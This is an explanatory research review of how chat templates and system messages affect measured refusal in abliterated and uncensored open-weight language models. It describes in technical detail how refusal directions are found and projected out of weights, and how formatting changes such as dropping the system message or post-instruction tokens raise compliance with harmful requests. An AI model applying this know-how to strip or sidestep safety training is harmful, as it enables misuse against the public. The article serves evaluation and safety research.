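# Chat templates and the measurement of refusal in abliterated and uncensored open-weight models

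## What refusal removal and chat templates are

Open-weight language models are models whose developers publish the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, run and alter. Most developers train these models to decline requests they consider harmful. Other people then remove that behaviour, either by editing the weights or by training the model further, and republish the result under labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The new version usually comes with a model card, a page of documentation on the hosting site. Many makers use the card to report a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declined.

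Reported refusal rates for edited models can be very low. dn2k's card for *Qwen3.8 27B OBLITERATED*, an edited version of an Alibaba model, lists zero refusals across 842 harmful prompts. The documentation of Heretic, a tool that automates the edit, lists 97 refusals in 100 harmful prompts for Google's original Gemma 3 12B and 3 for an edited version. Users sometimes still get refusals. In *There are still refusal behaviors*, Byerose posted a plain refusal from a model sold as uncensored. A reply blamed a wrong chat template, missing system tokens or heavy quantization (storing the weights at low numerical precision). Byerose promised to check, and the discussion closed. This is one anecdote, and quantization may well be the whole explanation. But makers commonly suspect formatting too. The card of another upload, also named *Qwen3.8 27B OBLITERATED*, carries a warning that system prompts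 can bring refusals back.

The maker and the disappointed user can both be right, because a refusal rate depends on both the model and the exact text it receives, and the chat template supplies part of that text. It is hard to establish how much the template matters after refusal removal, because few researchers have tested edited weights under several formats. Much of the evidence comes from original models, meaning the developer's own chat-trained release, or from pretrained-only models, which have had no chat training.

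### One conversation, one sequence of tokens

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the main site for sharing open models, explains that chat models do the same. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then on conversations written as a series of messages, each with a role (usually user, assistant or system) and some content. The chat template is the fixed pattern that turns such a list of messages into one string, adding role labels to show who is speaking and control tokens to mark where messages begin and end. This string, called the rendered prompt, is the model's only input.

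Chat templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral's template wraps the user's message in a pair of instruction markers and gives the assistant no label, while Zephyr's puts a label before each speaker's message.

The table shows four renderings of a harmless request, "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" They are based on a widely used format called ChatML, with the markers described in words.

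| Rendering | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Official template | opening marker, the label "user", line break, the request, closing marker, line break, opening marker, the label "assistant", line break |
| Official template with a system message | opening marker, the label "system", line break, "You are a helpful assistant.", closing marker, line break, then everything in the row above |
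| Altered role labels | the same as the official template, with "person" in place of "user" and "reply" in place of "assistant" |
| Raw completion | the request and nothing else |

In the official rendering, the tokens after the user's request are called post-instruction tokens. They consist of the closing marker, the line breaks, the next opening marker and the label "assistant". They are the same for every request and are the last thing the model processes before it starts to write. They mark the start of the reply. Without them, according to Hugging Face, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some templates add more tokens here, for instance through a thinking switch, a setting that turns the model's written reasoning before the answer on or off.

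The system message is text placed before the conversation to give the model general instructions. ChatML puts it in a separate message. The Llama 2 format, as printed in Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), puts it inside the user's message, before the request and between its own markers. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a comparison of removal methods on ten open models, that Google's Gemma 2 has no system role. The same system message can therefore become rather different token sequences in two models.

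Changing the role labels leaves every marker in place. The developers used the official labels throughout chat training, so the model may never have been trained on the substitutes in those positions, even though the change is trivial to a human reader. Raw completion drops the template altogether. Given a bare question, a model may answer it or write a second question, as if continuing a quiz sheet.

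Formatting alone can greatly change what a model does. The test in Towards Data Science ran seven chat models with and without their templates on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a required word count. Scores rose with the template, by 39 points for Zephyr-7B. None of the models had been abliterated, and IFEval measures instruction following, so the result is not evidence about refusal.

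The person running a test chooses the rendering. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used testing program, presents both the template and the system message as options for the evaluator to set. People who run models at home make the same choice, sometimes by accident. In the discussion *what template are we using?*, someone with an abliterated model complains of repetitive, run-on output and posts a template in the Llama 3 style. The template has no closing marker between the request and the assistant's label, which may be the cause. Another participant describes switching between two templates, one with tools and one without.

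### Abliteration and uncensored fine-tuning

Abliteration means editing a model's weights to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining. The classic version relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. As Young recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024, across 13 chat models, that adding this direction induced refusal and removing it suppressed refusal. The edit changes the weights so that the model's layers stop producing that direction. A few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor are enough. The term now also covers methods that don't use a refusal direction, such as Heretic's current default, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which searches for weight changes that make internal outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless requests. Neither version involves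 training the model on examples of compliant answers.

An uncensored fine-tune is made by training a model on chosen examples. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* describes how an early series was made. Many open chat models had been trained on answers written by ChatGPT, some of which were refusals. Hartford removed the refusals, along with answers that seemed biased, and trained on the rest in the same way as the censored version. "Uncensored" in this sense describes the training data, and the model may still refuse. When a user in the thread *Model is not uncensored* objected that a later Dolphin model had declined a drug question, Hartford replied that the instruction data contained no refusals, but that the underlying model had its own bias, which this training could not undo. Hartford added that the system prompt had a lot of influence. Other makers go further and train on harmful material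 itself, which *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from training on data with the refusals removed.

Abliteration and fine-tuning both alter the weights permanently. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, contrasts this with jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get past safety training that is still in place. Changing the template is like jailbreaking in that it alters the input and leaves the weights alone. But it can happen by accident, and it can make an unedited model more likely to comply or an edited one more likely to refuse.

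### Refusal rate, residual refusal and attack success rate

A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, so it depends on what counts as a refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) gave AI judges a written definition. A response is a refusal if it clearly declines to comply, or if it is softer but leaves the request unfulfilled, such as general safety advice. A response that attempts the request is a non-refusal. Makers of edited models often use a cheaper method, counting responses that contain stock refusal phrases, which introduces its own errors.

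amarck, in *Qwen3.8-27B-Heretic*, gives a count of that kind: refusal keywords in 66 of 100 responses, from an edited version of the same Alibaba model for which dn2k reports no refusals at all. The edits differ and so do the prompts, which makes the two numbers useless as a comparison. amarck at least cautions that the count is not a comprehensive safety evaluation. (The card also refers to the original model as the "base model", a phrase that researchers normally keep for a pretrained-only model. Readers of these cards have to work out which is meant.)

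Residual refusal is the share of harmful test requests that a model still refuses after removal. Young measured it on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits, and labeled the responses with an automatic judge, WildGuard. The original Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the prompts. After removal by four different methods, the refusal rate ranged from 14.0% to 74.3%. Removal is evidently a matter of degree, and readers can't tell from a label such as "abliterated" how much refusal remains. Young ran every model with its own chat template, the system message "You are a helpful assistant." and reasoning turned off. This is the right design for comparing edits, but it doesn't show how the edited models would behave with a different system message or none.

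Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate (ASR) instead. This is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. The remaining responses include both refusals and responses that neither refuse nor help, so subtracting the ASR from 100% can overstate the refusal rate. Young's sorting procedure puts some of these unhelpful non-refusals in a separate category. It first classes responses as degenerate if they are empty, repetitive or largely unprintable. It then counts the rest as refusals if WildGuard labelled them as such, and as compliance otherwise.

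Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 10, produces gibberish for 15, goes off topic in 5 and complies with 70. The attack success rate (ASR) is 70%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 30%, but the refusal rate is only 10%. Judges could also disagree about the five off-topic replies, because Young's procedure would count them as compliance and a judge looking for harmful content would not.

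The same caution applies to real averages. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe prompts and found they complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. This difference is large enough to show that removal generally works, but the remaining 20% for modified models does not measure residual refusal.

This distinction matters when the template varies, because an ill-fitting template can produce exactly these in-between failures. A model that continues the user's question, for example, has neither refused nor complied. An evaluator who infers refusal from the ASR would wrongly record a rise in refusal under the unfamiliar format, while one who counts refusal phrases in the same responses might record a fall.

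### How common these models are and who relies on the claims

The most systematic recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and finds 12,360 repositories: 3,471 newly uncensored models, 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets. After Heretic appeared in late 2025, production rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338. The totals are approximate because 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI classifier and no human checked its accuracy.

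Later counts are narrower. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. According to research it cites by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, abliterated models on the site now outnumber those made by other removal methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. These counts are not directly comparable because each uses a different definition. Lin and colleagues had already found 11,598 uncensored models in 2025, but they included models that never had safeguards to remove, such as the pretrained-only Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads.

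The repackaged copies may matter as much for measurement as the total. 10a Labs found that people repackage each newly uncensored model 2.4 times on average, mostly to make it run on ordinary computers. A downloaded copy may well run at lower precision than the model's maker used, and with a chat template the maker never tested.

Several groups have reason to care whether a claim of refusal removal holds outside the maker's own test. Some researchers need a model that will not refuse. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to such models for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and for testing AI agents. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. An unexpected refusal in this kind of work leaves data missing.

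For capability evaluators, a refusal looks like a failure on the task, and removal is supposed to prevent that. In September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's researchers found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once they had removed its safety restrictions. If some refusal survives under the evaluator's template, the measured capability comes out too low. A model that complies may also still be unable to do the task. Young cites a case in which removing a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

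People who assess misuse risk face the opposite error, underestimating what a model will do. NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in late April 2026, and legislators or hosting companies may well ask how dangerous a particular release is. A refusal under one chat format is weak reassurance, because anyone who downloads the weights can use another format.

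## Why removal is tied to the template it was measured on

The classic method for removing refusal first locates it inside the model using prompts formatted with the chat template. The model is then edited in a way that affects how it processes all text, whatever the format. Because refusal was measured in only one format, success there is evidence that the edit will work in others, but doesn't guarantee it.

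### Finding the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) developed the method on 13 original models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The method relies on how a transformer, the type of network used in all these models, stores intermediate results. At each token position, the network keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, partly by fetching information from earlier positions through attention. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. The last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token.

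Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tokens before the request contain nothing about it, while the post-instruction tokens can contain a summary of all of it. The post-instruction tokens are also the same in every prompt, so a difference in activations between two prompts at one of these positions can't come from the token itself. This makes them a convenient place to look for a refusal signal.

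Arditi and colleagues put 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions into each model's default template and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction position. For each combination of position i and layer l they computed

r(i, l) = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal of the harmful prompts, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where removing a vector might only block the opening words of a refusal.

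Generating full responses for every candidate would have been slow, so the procedure estimated refusal from the first token of the reply. Llama-3 typically opens a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", so the probability of "I" straight after the template is a fair estimate of the probability of refusal. The procedure therefore depends on the template in two ways. The activations are measured on it, and the score makes sense only if the next token opens a reply. In raw completion, the next token may continue the user's sentence instead, so a high probability of "I" would be poor evidence of refusal.

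The best position varied by model. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token of the template, but in both Llama-3 models it came from the closing marker directly after the request. Changing the end of the template, or adding tokens there that open a passage of written reasoning, may remove the position where the researchers measured the vector.

### The projection in two dimensions

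Write r̂ for the chosen vector scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation x, Arditi and colleagues used the projection

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x in that direction, which the subtraction removes.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages at the chosen layer and position were (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless average, r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from (2, 1) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Later layers can therefore no longer use the average difference at this position to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless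 ones, although individual prompts still differ from one another.

One can apply the projection while the model runs, at every layer and every token position. Alternatively, one can build it into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Editing the weights is equivalent to removing r̂ from the activations at run time, as Arditi and colleagues prove in an appendix. The edited embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their first vectors, produces nothing along r̂. The edited layers add nothing along r̂ either, so the running total of all these outputs never has a component in that direction.

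In Llama-3 8B, 95% of responses to harmful instructions contained a stock refusal phrase before removal, and 1% did afterward. The share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. This share stayed higher because some responses neither refused nor contained anything harmful. The edited model could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the edit had not simply disabled the phrases.

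### When removal carries over to another format

The vector r̂ was estimated and selected under one template, but the same edited weights process every prompt, whether it is in ChatML, a bare question or a page of a novel. If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, it follows algebraically that the component along r̂ is zero at every position under every format. Experiments are needed to determine whether refusal under another format also runs along r̂.

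Let s be the difference between the harmful and harmless average activations under the new format, and let r̂ be the removed direction. If s lies entirely along r̂, removal carries over completely. Any part of s in another direction survives. Projection leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of s, where c is the cosine of the angle between s and r̂ (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles).

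With the same r̂ as before, a new format might leave the harmless average at (2, 1) but move the harmful one to (2, 6). The gap is then (0, 5), which has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 to r̂. After projection, the harmful average is (−1.6, 1.2) and the harmless one is again (0.8, −0.6), so they are 3 apart. The edit closed the entire gap under the first format but leaves 60% of it under the second, although the two directions are only 37 degrees apart. With a cosine of 0.98, it would still leave about a fifth of the gap.

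The leftover gap may not cause refusal, since it may have no effect on later layers or may reflect only the topics of the prompts. The example also treats activations as fixed, but in a real edited model every layer receives altered input from the layers before it. A high cosine between the refusal directions of two formats therefore suggests that the edit will carry over, but neither a high nor a low cosine can prove whether it will. Edits that don't use a refusal direction, such as Heretic's current default, also act at every position, but they aren't mathematically guaranteed to zero the component along any particular direction under an untested format.

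Arditi and colleagues found signs that the refusal direction is not specific to the end of the chat template. They took the refusal directions of four chat models and looked for them in those models and in their pretrained-only counterparts. They left out the post-instruction tokens and read the activations at a plain newline after the instruction. The chat models still received the opening part of their template, while the pretrained-only models received no template. In both kinds of model, activations on harmful instructions resembled the refusal direction much more than activations on harmless ones did. So the direction exists before chat training and appears without an assistant label. However, the researchers compared only activations and did not count refusals under that format. They also concede that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal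 itself.

They ran their edited models without a template only to test general knowledge, reasoning, and how well the models predicted ordinary web text. Llama-3 8B's prediction error on web text rose only slightly, from 2.348 before the edit to 2.362 after. This suggests that the edit had few side effects under raw completion, but it isn't evidence about refusal. They tested refusal using each model's default template, with and without a system message, and found that the system message alone could make a large difference in one model family.

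### Refusal without the post-instruction tokens

If the end of the template triggers refusal, removing it should weaken refusal even in an unedited model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three unedited models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They used harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and kept the part of the template before the request.

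| Original model | Refusal with post-instruction tokens | Refusal without them | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 |

These effects are large for such a small change, which in Llama-2 removes only one closing instruction marker. Some of the fall in refusals may not reflect compliance, because Zhao and colleagues scored refusal by searching for stock phrases, so a response that merely continued the user's message counted as a non-refusal. But at least some of it does, since their sample outputs show Llama-2 beginning to write a fake news article that it had refused to write under the full template.

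All three models in the table still refused most of the requests when these tokens were missing, so the evidence that refusal depends on them is limited. Either the models can form a refusal from the request alone, or they sometimes write the missing tokens themselves and then refuse. The experiment does not rule out the second explanation.

If an abliterated Llama-3 refuses few requests in a test that omits the post-instruction tokens, the edit may be less responsible than it seems. Omitting those tokens alone lowered the original model's refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9%.

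Zhao and colleagues then compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so to separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the states for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. The states for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and to those for other refused requests at the end of the template. The model seems to encode harmfulness by the end of the request and refusal by the end of the template.

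To test this causally, they computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. They then appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". If the two directions had encoded the same thing, both pushes should have changed the answer. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

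By the formula above, projecting out one vector leaves 99.5% of another's length when the cosine between them is 0.1. An abliterated model may therefore still represent a request as harmful, even though this no longer leads to refusal as it usually would. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept such instructions, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed.

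Whether abliteration holds under other templates then depends on how recognizing harm leads to refusal. In the original Llama-3, pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, so the connection is strong in at least one model, though it was much weaker in Qwen2 and Llama-2. If the connection always runs through the refusal direction, abliteration breaks it under every template. If another route exists, a different template might activate it. Zhao and colleagues did not test for such a route by removing the refusal direction, and they did not try their fine-tuned models under other templates.

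### Whether safety decisions rest on the template

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that the template matters for safety. It argues that chat models have learned a shortcut of relying too heavily on information gathered in the tokens after the instruction, which it calls the template region. The study covered six original models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

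Each layer has many attention heads, which independently fetch information from earlier positions. Leong and colleagues first paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens, and compared which earlier positions the heads attended to from the last position. On harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template region. For example, one head in Llama-3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to the label "assistant" when the request was harmful. This is weak evidence by itself, because a head can attend to a token that has little influence on the answer.

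The researchers ran a model on a harmful request but replaced some of its intermediate results with those from a harmless one. They estimated the effect on compliance from the model's final internal state. In the template region, changing a small number of important attention heads was enough to move the model strongly towards compliance. In the request itself, the effect was much smaller in most models, even with many heads changed. In a further experiment, the researchers kept up the replacement in the template region while the models wrote their answers, and the models complied about as often as under specialized jailbreaks, or more often.

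This fits the findings of Zhao and colleagues. A model could detect harm by the end of the request and pass that information to the template tokens, where the last position reads it. Changing the request's intermediate results would then come too late.

But the template was present in all of these experiments. Replacing the contents of the template tokens gives the model a false signal that the request is safe, whereas removing the tokens leaves it with no signal at that point, so it has to work from the request. Zhao and colleagues tested models without the template tokens, and the models mostly still refused. Leong and colleagues' results show that safety decisions rely on the template region when there is one, but not that refusal disappears without it. They also say that not every safety-trained model need have this weakness.

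Another of their results supports transfer. They computed difference-in-means vectors, similar to the refusal direction, from the template positions of Llama-3 8B and used them to classify text as the model wrote it. Vectors from the middle layers could still separate harmful from harmless responses with high accuracy over the first 50 tokens, well outside the template region. Adding such a vector back whenever it detected harmful output also restored refusals, cutting the success rate of one kind of automated attack on the model from 29.6% to 3.1%. A direction measured in the template can evidently still detect harmful output and restore refusals elsewhere in the text, which it would also have to do to transfer to another format. However, these tests used replies that followed the usual template.

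### More than one refusal direction

The discussion so far has treated refusal as a single behavior that a model either shows or doesn't. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three original models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds concerned hate speech, crime or other unsafe content. Others had nothing to do with safety, such as declining a request that lacks essential information or treats the model as a person.

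The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2, the directions for hate speech and assistance with crime were close (cosine 0.92), but the general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet when Joad and colleagues added these vectors to the models' activations, nearly all of them increased refusal. In Gemma 2, each of the 11 raised refusal to at least 92% on prompts that called for it and at least 93% on benign prompts. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. One direction produced complaints that the request was unclear, and another produced reminders that the model has no body. There were exceptions, such as the incomplete-request direction, which had essentially no effect on Qwen's refusal rate.

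Adding a vector tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, but abliteration depends on whether refusal can happen without it. The removal results count against relying on the single-direction account in practice, because the directions were far from interchangeable. After Joad and colleagues projected a safety direction out of Gemma 2, the model refused none of the test requests about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Llama-3 also kept some safety refusals, including 43% in one set of requests with safety concerns.

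The share of refusals a direction removed depended heavily on the prompts used to extract it. In Gemma 2, the direction from one set of safety prompts removed 1.8% of refusals, while the direction from another set, drawn from the same collection but filtered differently, removed 75.8%. With one recipe that mixed prompts from all 11 categories, repeating the random draw changed the result in Qwen 7B from 16.8% to 63.8%. A researcher who extracts one direction under each of two templates, using different prompts for each, could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the template.

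Some directions may have removed little refusal because they were extracted from the wrong layer or position, not because a separate mechanism was involved. Joad and colleagues extracted all 11 directions for a given model at the same layer and position, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched for the best location for their vector. Joad and colleagues also found that the different kinds of refusal have much in common. They broke Gemma 2's activations down into thousands of simpler features and listed the 1,000 most associated with each kind of refusal. Nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists, though this is probably partly because the lists mostly shared the same benign comparison prompts.

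One of their comparisons comes close to a test across formats. They extracted a direction from prompts in which the user's turn told the model to answer only with a word of compliance or a fixed refusal sentence, then tested it on ordinary requests. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this direction removed 45.3% of refusals, against 84.0% for their standard direction. In Gemma 2, it removed 18.9%, against 75.8%. A direction measured in one prompting situation thus carried over only partly to another. However, the comparison changed the wording of the user's turn and kept the same chat template. The two directions may also have come from different requests, which is a serious complication given the results just described.

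Joad and colleagues have better support for their refusal counts. They checked WildGuard, which Young also used, against 401 responses on which three human annotators agreed, and its labels matched theirs on 96.3%. Phrase matching, which Zhao and colleagues used for their table, matched the annotators on 90.0%. The responses came from models under their normal prompts, so phrase matching may well do worse on the odd text that a damaged template can produce.

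### What each account predicts for a new template

On the single-direction account, an abliterated model should rarely refuse under any template. The template may affect how strongly the original model would have expressed the refusal direction, but the edited model can't express it at all. Responses might get worse under an unfamiliar format, but they should ramble or go off topic rather than refuse. If safety refusals clearly returned under some format in a model with a complete edit, that would be strong evidence against this account.

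Work on the template region found that original models refuse less without their post-instruction tokens. The edited model should not be especially sensitive to losing these tokens, because the edit has already removed the refusal direction at those positions. Dropping them should lower residual refusal a little further or leave it unchanged, and there is no obvious reason for refusal to return. The effect of replacing them with different tokens is harder to predict, because the model might gather the same information there in a somewhat different direction. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Leong and colleagues tested substitutes.

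If there are several refusal directions, a new template could bring refusals back by triggering a different kind. A request without its usual markers may look unfinished, and the model may respond that it doesn't understand or can't help. In all three models that Joad and colleagues tested, refusals of incomplete requests survived the removal of a safety direction. A tester who counted phrases such as "I can't" would wrongly report that safety behaviour had returned. Applying this result to templates is an extrapolation, because Joad and colleagues used requests with incomplete content but intact formatting.

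There is evidence that the direction also appears outside the template region, so its removal is likely to transfer substantially to other templates, at least for plainly harmful requests. Complete transfer is more doubtful, because some safety refusals survive in Llama-3 even under its normal template. None of these four papers reports testing a published abliterated or uncensored model under several chat templates. Arditi and colleagues came closest by varying the system message on models they had edited themselves.

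## How the system message changes refusal after removal

An edited model can look far more compliant when its default system message is left out. Arditi and colleagues showed this with six models from which they had removed the refusal direction. They gave each model the 159 "standard" harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set for attacks on safety training, once with the developer's default system message and once with none. They used HarmBench's classifier to label each response as compliant or not. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and, in brackets, the number of requests it represents.

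| Edited model | ASR with default message | ASR without message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% (36) | 79.9% (127) |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% (11) | 61.0% (97) |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% (7) | 62.9% (100) |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% (126) | 74.8% (119) |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% (134) | 74.8% (119) |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% (124) | 79.2% (126) |

With the same weights, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with either 36 or 127 of 159 requests, depending on the system message. Its maker could truthfully report either count, but the first suggests that the edit mostly failed and the second that it mostly worked. For Qwen 7B the counts are 126 and 119, which both suggest that the edit mostly worked.

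The system message affects which model looks more compliant. With the default messages, the edited Qwen 7B complied 3.5 times as often as the edited Llama-2 7B. Without them, Llama-2 7B complied slightly more often. The edit also seems to work less well on larger Llama-2 models when the message is present, but without it the 13B and 70B versions score about the same.

With 159 requests, each rate has a standard error of up to about four points. The Llama-2 gaps of 54 to 59 points are much too large to be due to chance, but the differences for Qwen 7B and 72B could easily be. The difference for Qwen 14B is borderline and in the opposite direction, as the model complied with 15 more requests with the default message than without it.

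The edited Llama-2 7B failed to comply with 123 requests when given its default system message, and Arditi and colleagues don't report how many of those responses were refusals. That message includes instructions to keep answers safe, unbiased and positive, and to explain the problem if a question makes no sense. A model following them might write something harmless on the same topic instead of refusing. Refusal is probably the main reason for the drop in compliance, but the table doesn't establish that.

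HarmBench's rules require the default system message. Arditi and colleagues consider this sensible for models available only through a company's service, but less so for open weights, since anyone running the model can leave the message out. The rule also affects comparisons between methods. With the message, the edit did worse on Llama-2 7B than GCG, which succeeded 34.5% of the time. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of extra text to add to each request. The table has no GCG result without the message, so it doesn't show which method would do better in that case.

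### The missing rates for the original models

Arditi and colleagues report HarmBench rates for the original models only with the default system message. The rates are 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0% for the three Llama-2 models in order of size, and 7.0%, 9.5% and 8.5% for the Qwen models. There are no rates for the original models without a message, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the 79.9% for Llama-2 7B is due to the edit and how much to omitting the message.

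With the system message, the edit raised Llama-2 7B's compliance rate from 0.0% to 22.6%. Without the message, the edited model's rate was 79.9%, but the original model's rate is missing. If that missing rate were 5%, the edit would have added 74.9 points, but if it were 40%, the edit would have added only 39.9. The edit has a larger effect without the message than with it only if the missing rate is below 57.3%.

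The original Llama-2 very probably refuses most harmful requests even without its default system message. The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list for their experiments contain no system message, and their original models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in another test set, JailbreakBench. This evidence depends on those runs having followed the listed templates. The requests and scoring were also different, so the JailbreakBench result can't replace the missing measurement.

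The comparison between the two runs of the edited model doesn't depend on what the original model would have done. Adding the system message to the same edited weights cut the number of requests the model complied with from 127 to 36. At least for Llama-2, this is good evidence for the warning on some model cards that a system prompt can bring refusals back.

### Does the wording explain the gap?

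Llama-2's default system message includes explicit safety guidance, while Qwen's is just "You are a helpful assistant." Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this difference explained the gap, so they gave Llama-2's message to two edited Qwen models. Compliance fell from 79.2% to 75.5% (126 to 120 requests) in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% (134 to 124 requests) in the 14B model. The drop in Llama-2 7B with the same message was 57 points, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

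Arditi and colleagues don't report the reverse swap, in which the edited Llama-2 would run with Qwen's neutral system message. That test would have shown whether Llama-2 reacts to any system message or only to one about safety.

Both edited 7B models were tested under 12 system-message conditions. One had no message, one had an empty string, and one used Llama-2's default. The other nine messages all mentioned safety, ethics or harmful content, and ranged from a four-word instruction to a long description of an ethical adviser. Llama-2's compliance averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen's averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

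The paper gives only the average and the spread, but these reveal some of the pattern. Twelve results averaging 30.0% add up to 360. Subtracting 79.9 for no message and 22.6 for the default leaves 257.5, an average of about 26% for the remaining ten. If the empty string had about the same effect as no message, the nine other safety messages averaged about 20%. Two results near 80% and ten near 20% would have a standard deviation of 22 or 23 points, close to the reported figure. Other patterns could produce the same numbers, but this one is simple and plausible. It would mean that almost any mention of safety sharply reduces compliance in the edited Llama-2, and that the exact wording matters much less.

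Arditi and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions than other families do, and they leave a systematic study to others. This describes the difference more than it explains it. At least two explanations are possible, but neither has been tested. The edit may have missed a signal that appears only with a system message, since the refusal direction came from prompts without one. But the same mismatch existed for Qwen, where the edit held up well. Alternatively, the edited Llama-2 may simply follow an instruction to avoid harmful content, as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. Removing the refusal direction is meant to leave instruction-following intact, so the model could decline without its usual refusal mechanism.

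### Extracting a direction under one message and testing under another

The opposite mismatch, with a system message during extraction but not during the test, can also matter. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing a refusal direction from internal activations instead of output words. In one experiment, the researchers used a system message that made models refuse everything, including harmless requests. They then removed the chosen direction and tested the models on 512 harmful prompts with no system message. In a second version, they extracted the candidate directions without the message and added it only when choosing among them. The table shows results for the standard projection.

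| Edited model | ASR, message present during extraction and choice | ASR, message present during choice only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 89% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 5% | 0% |

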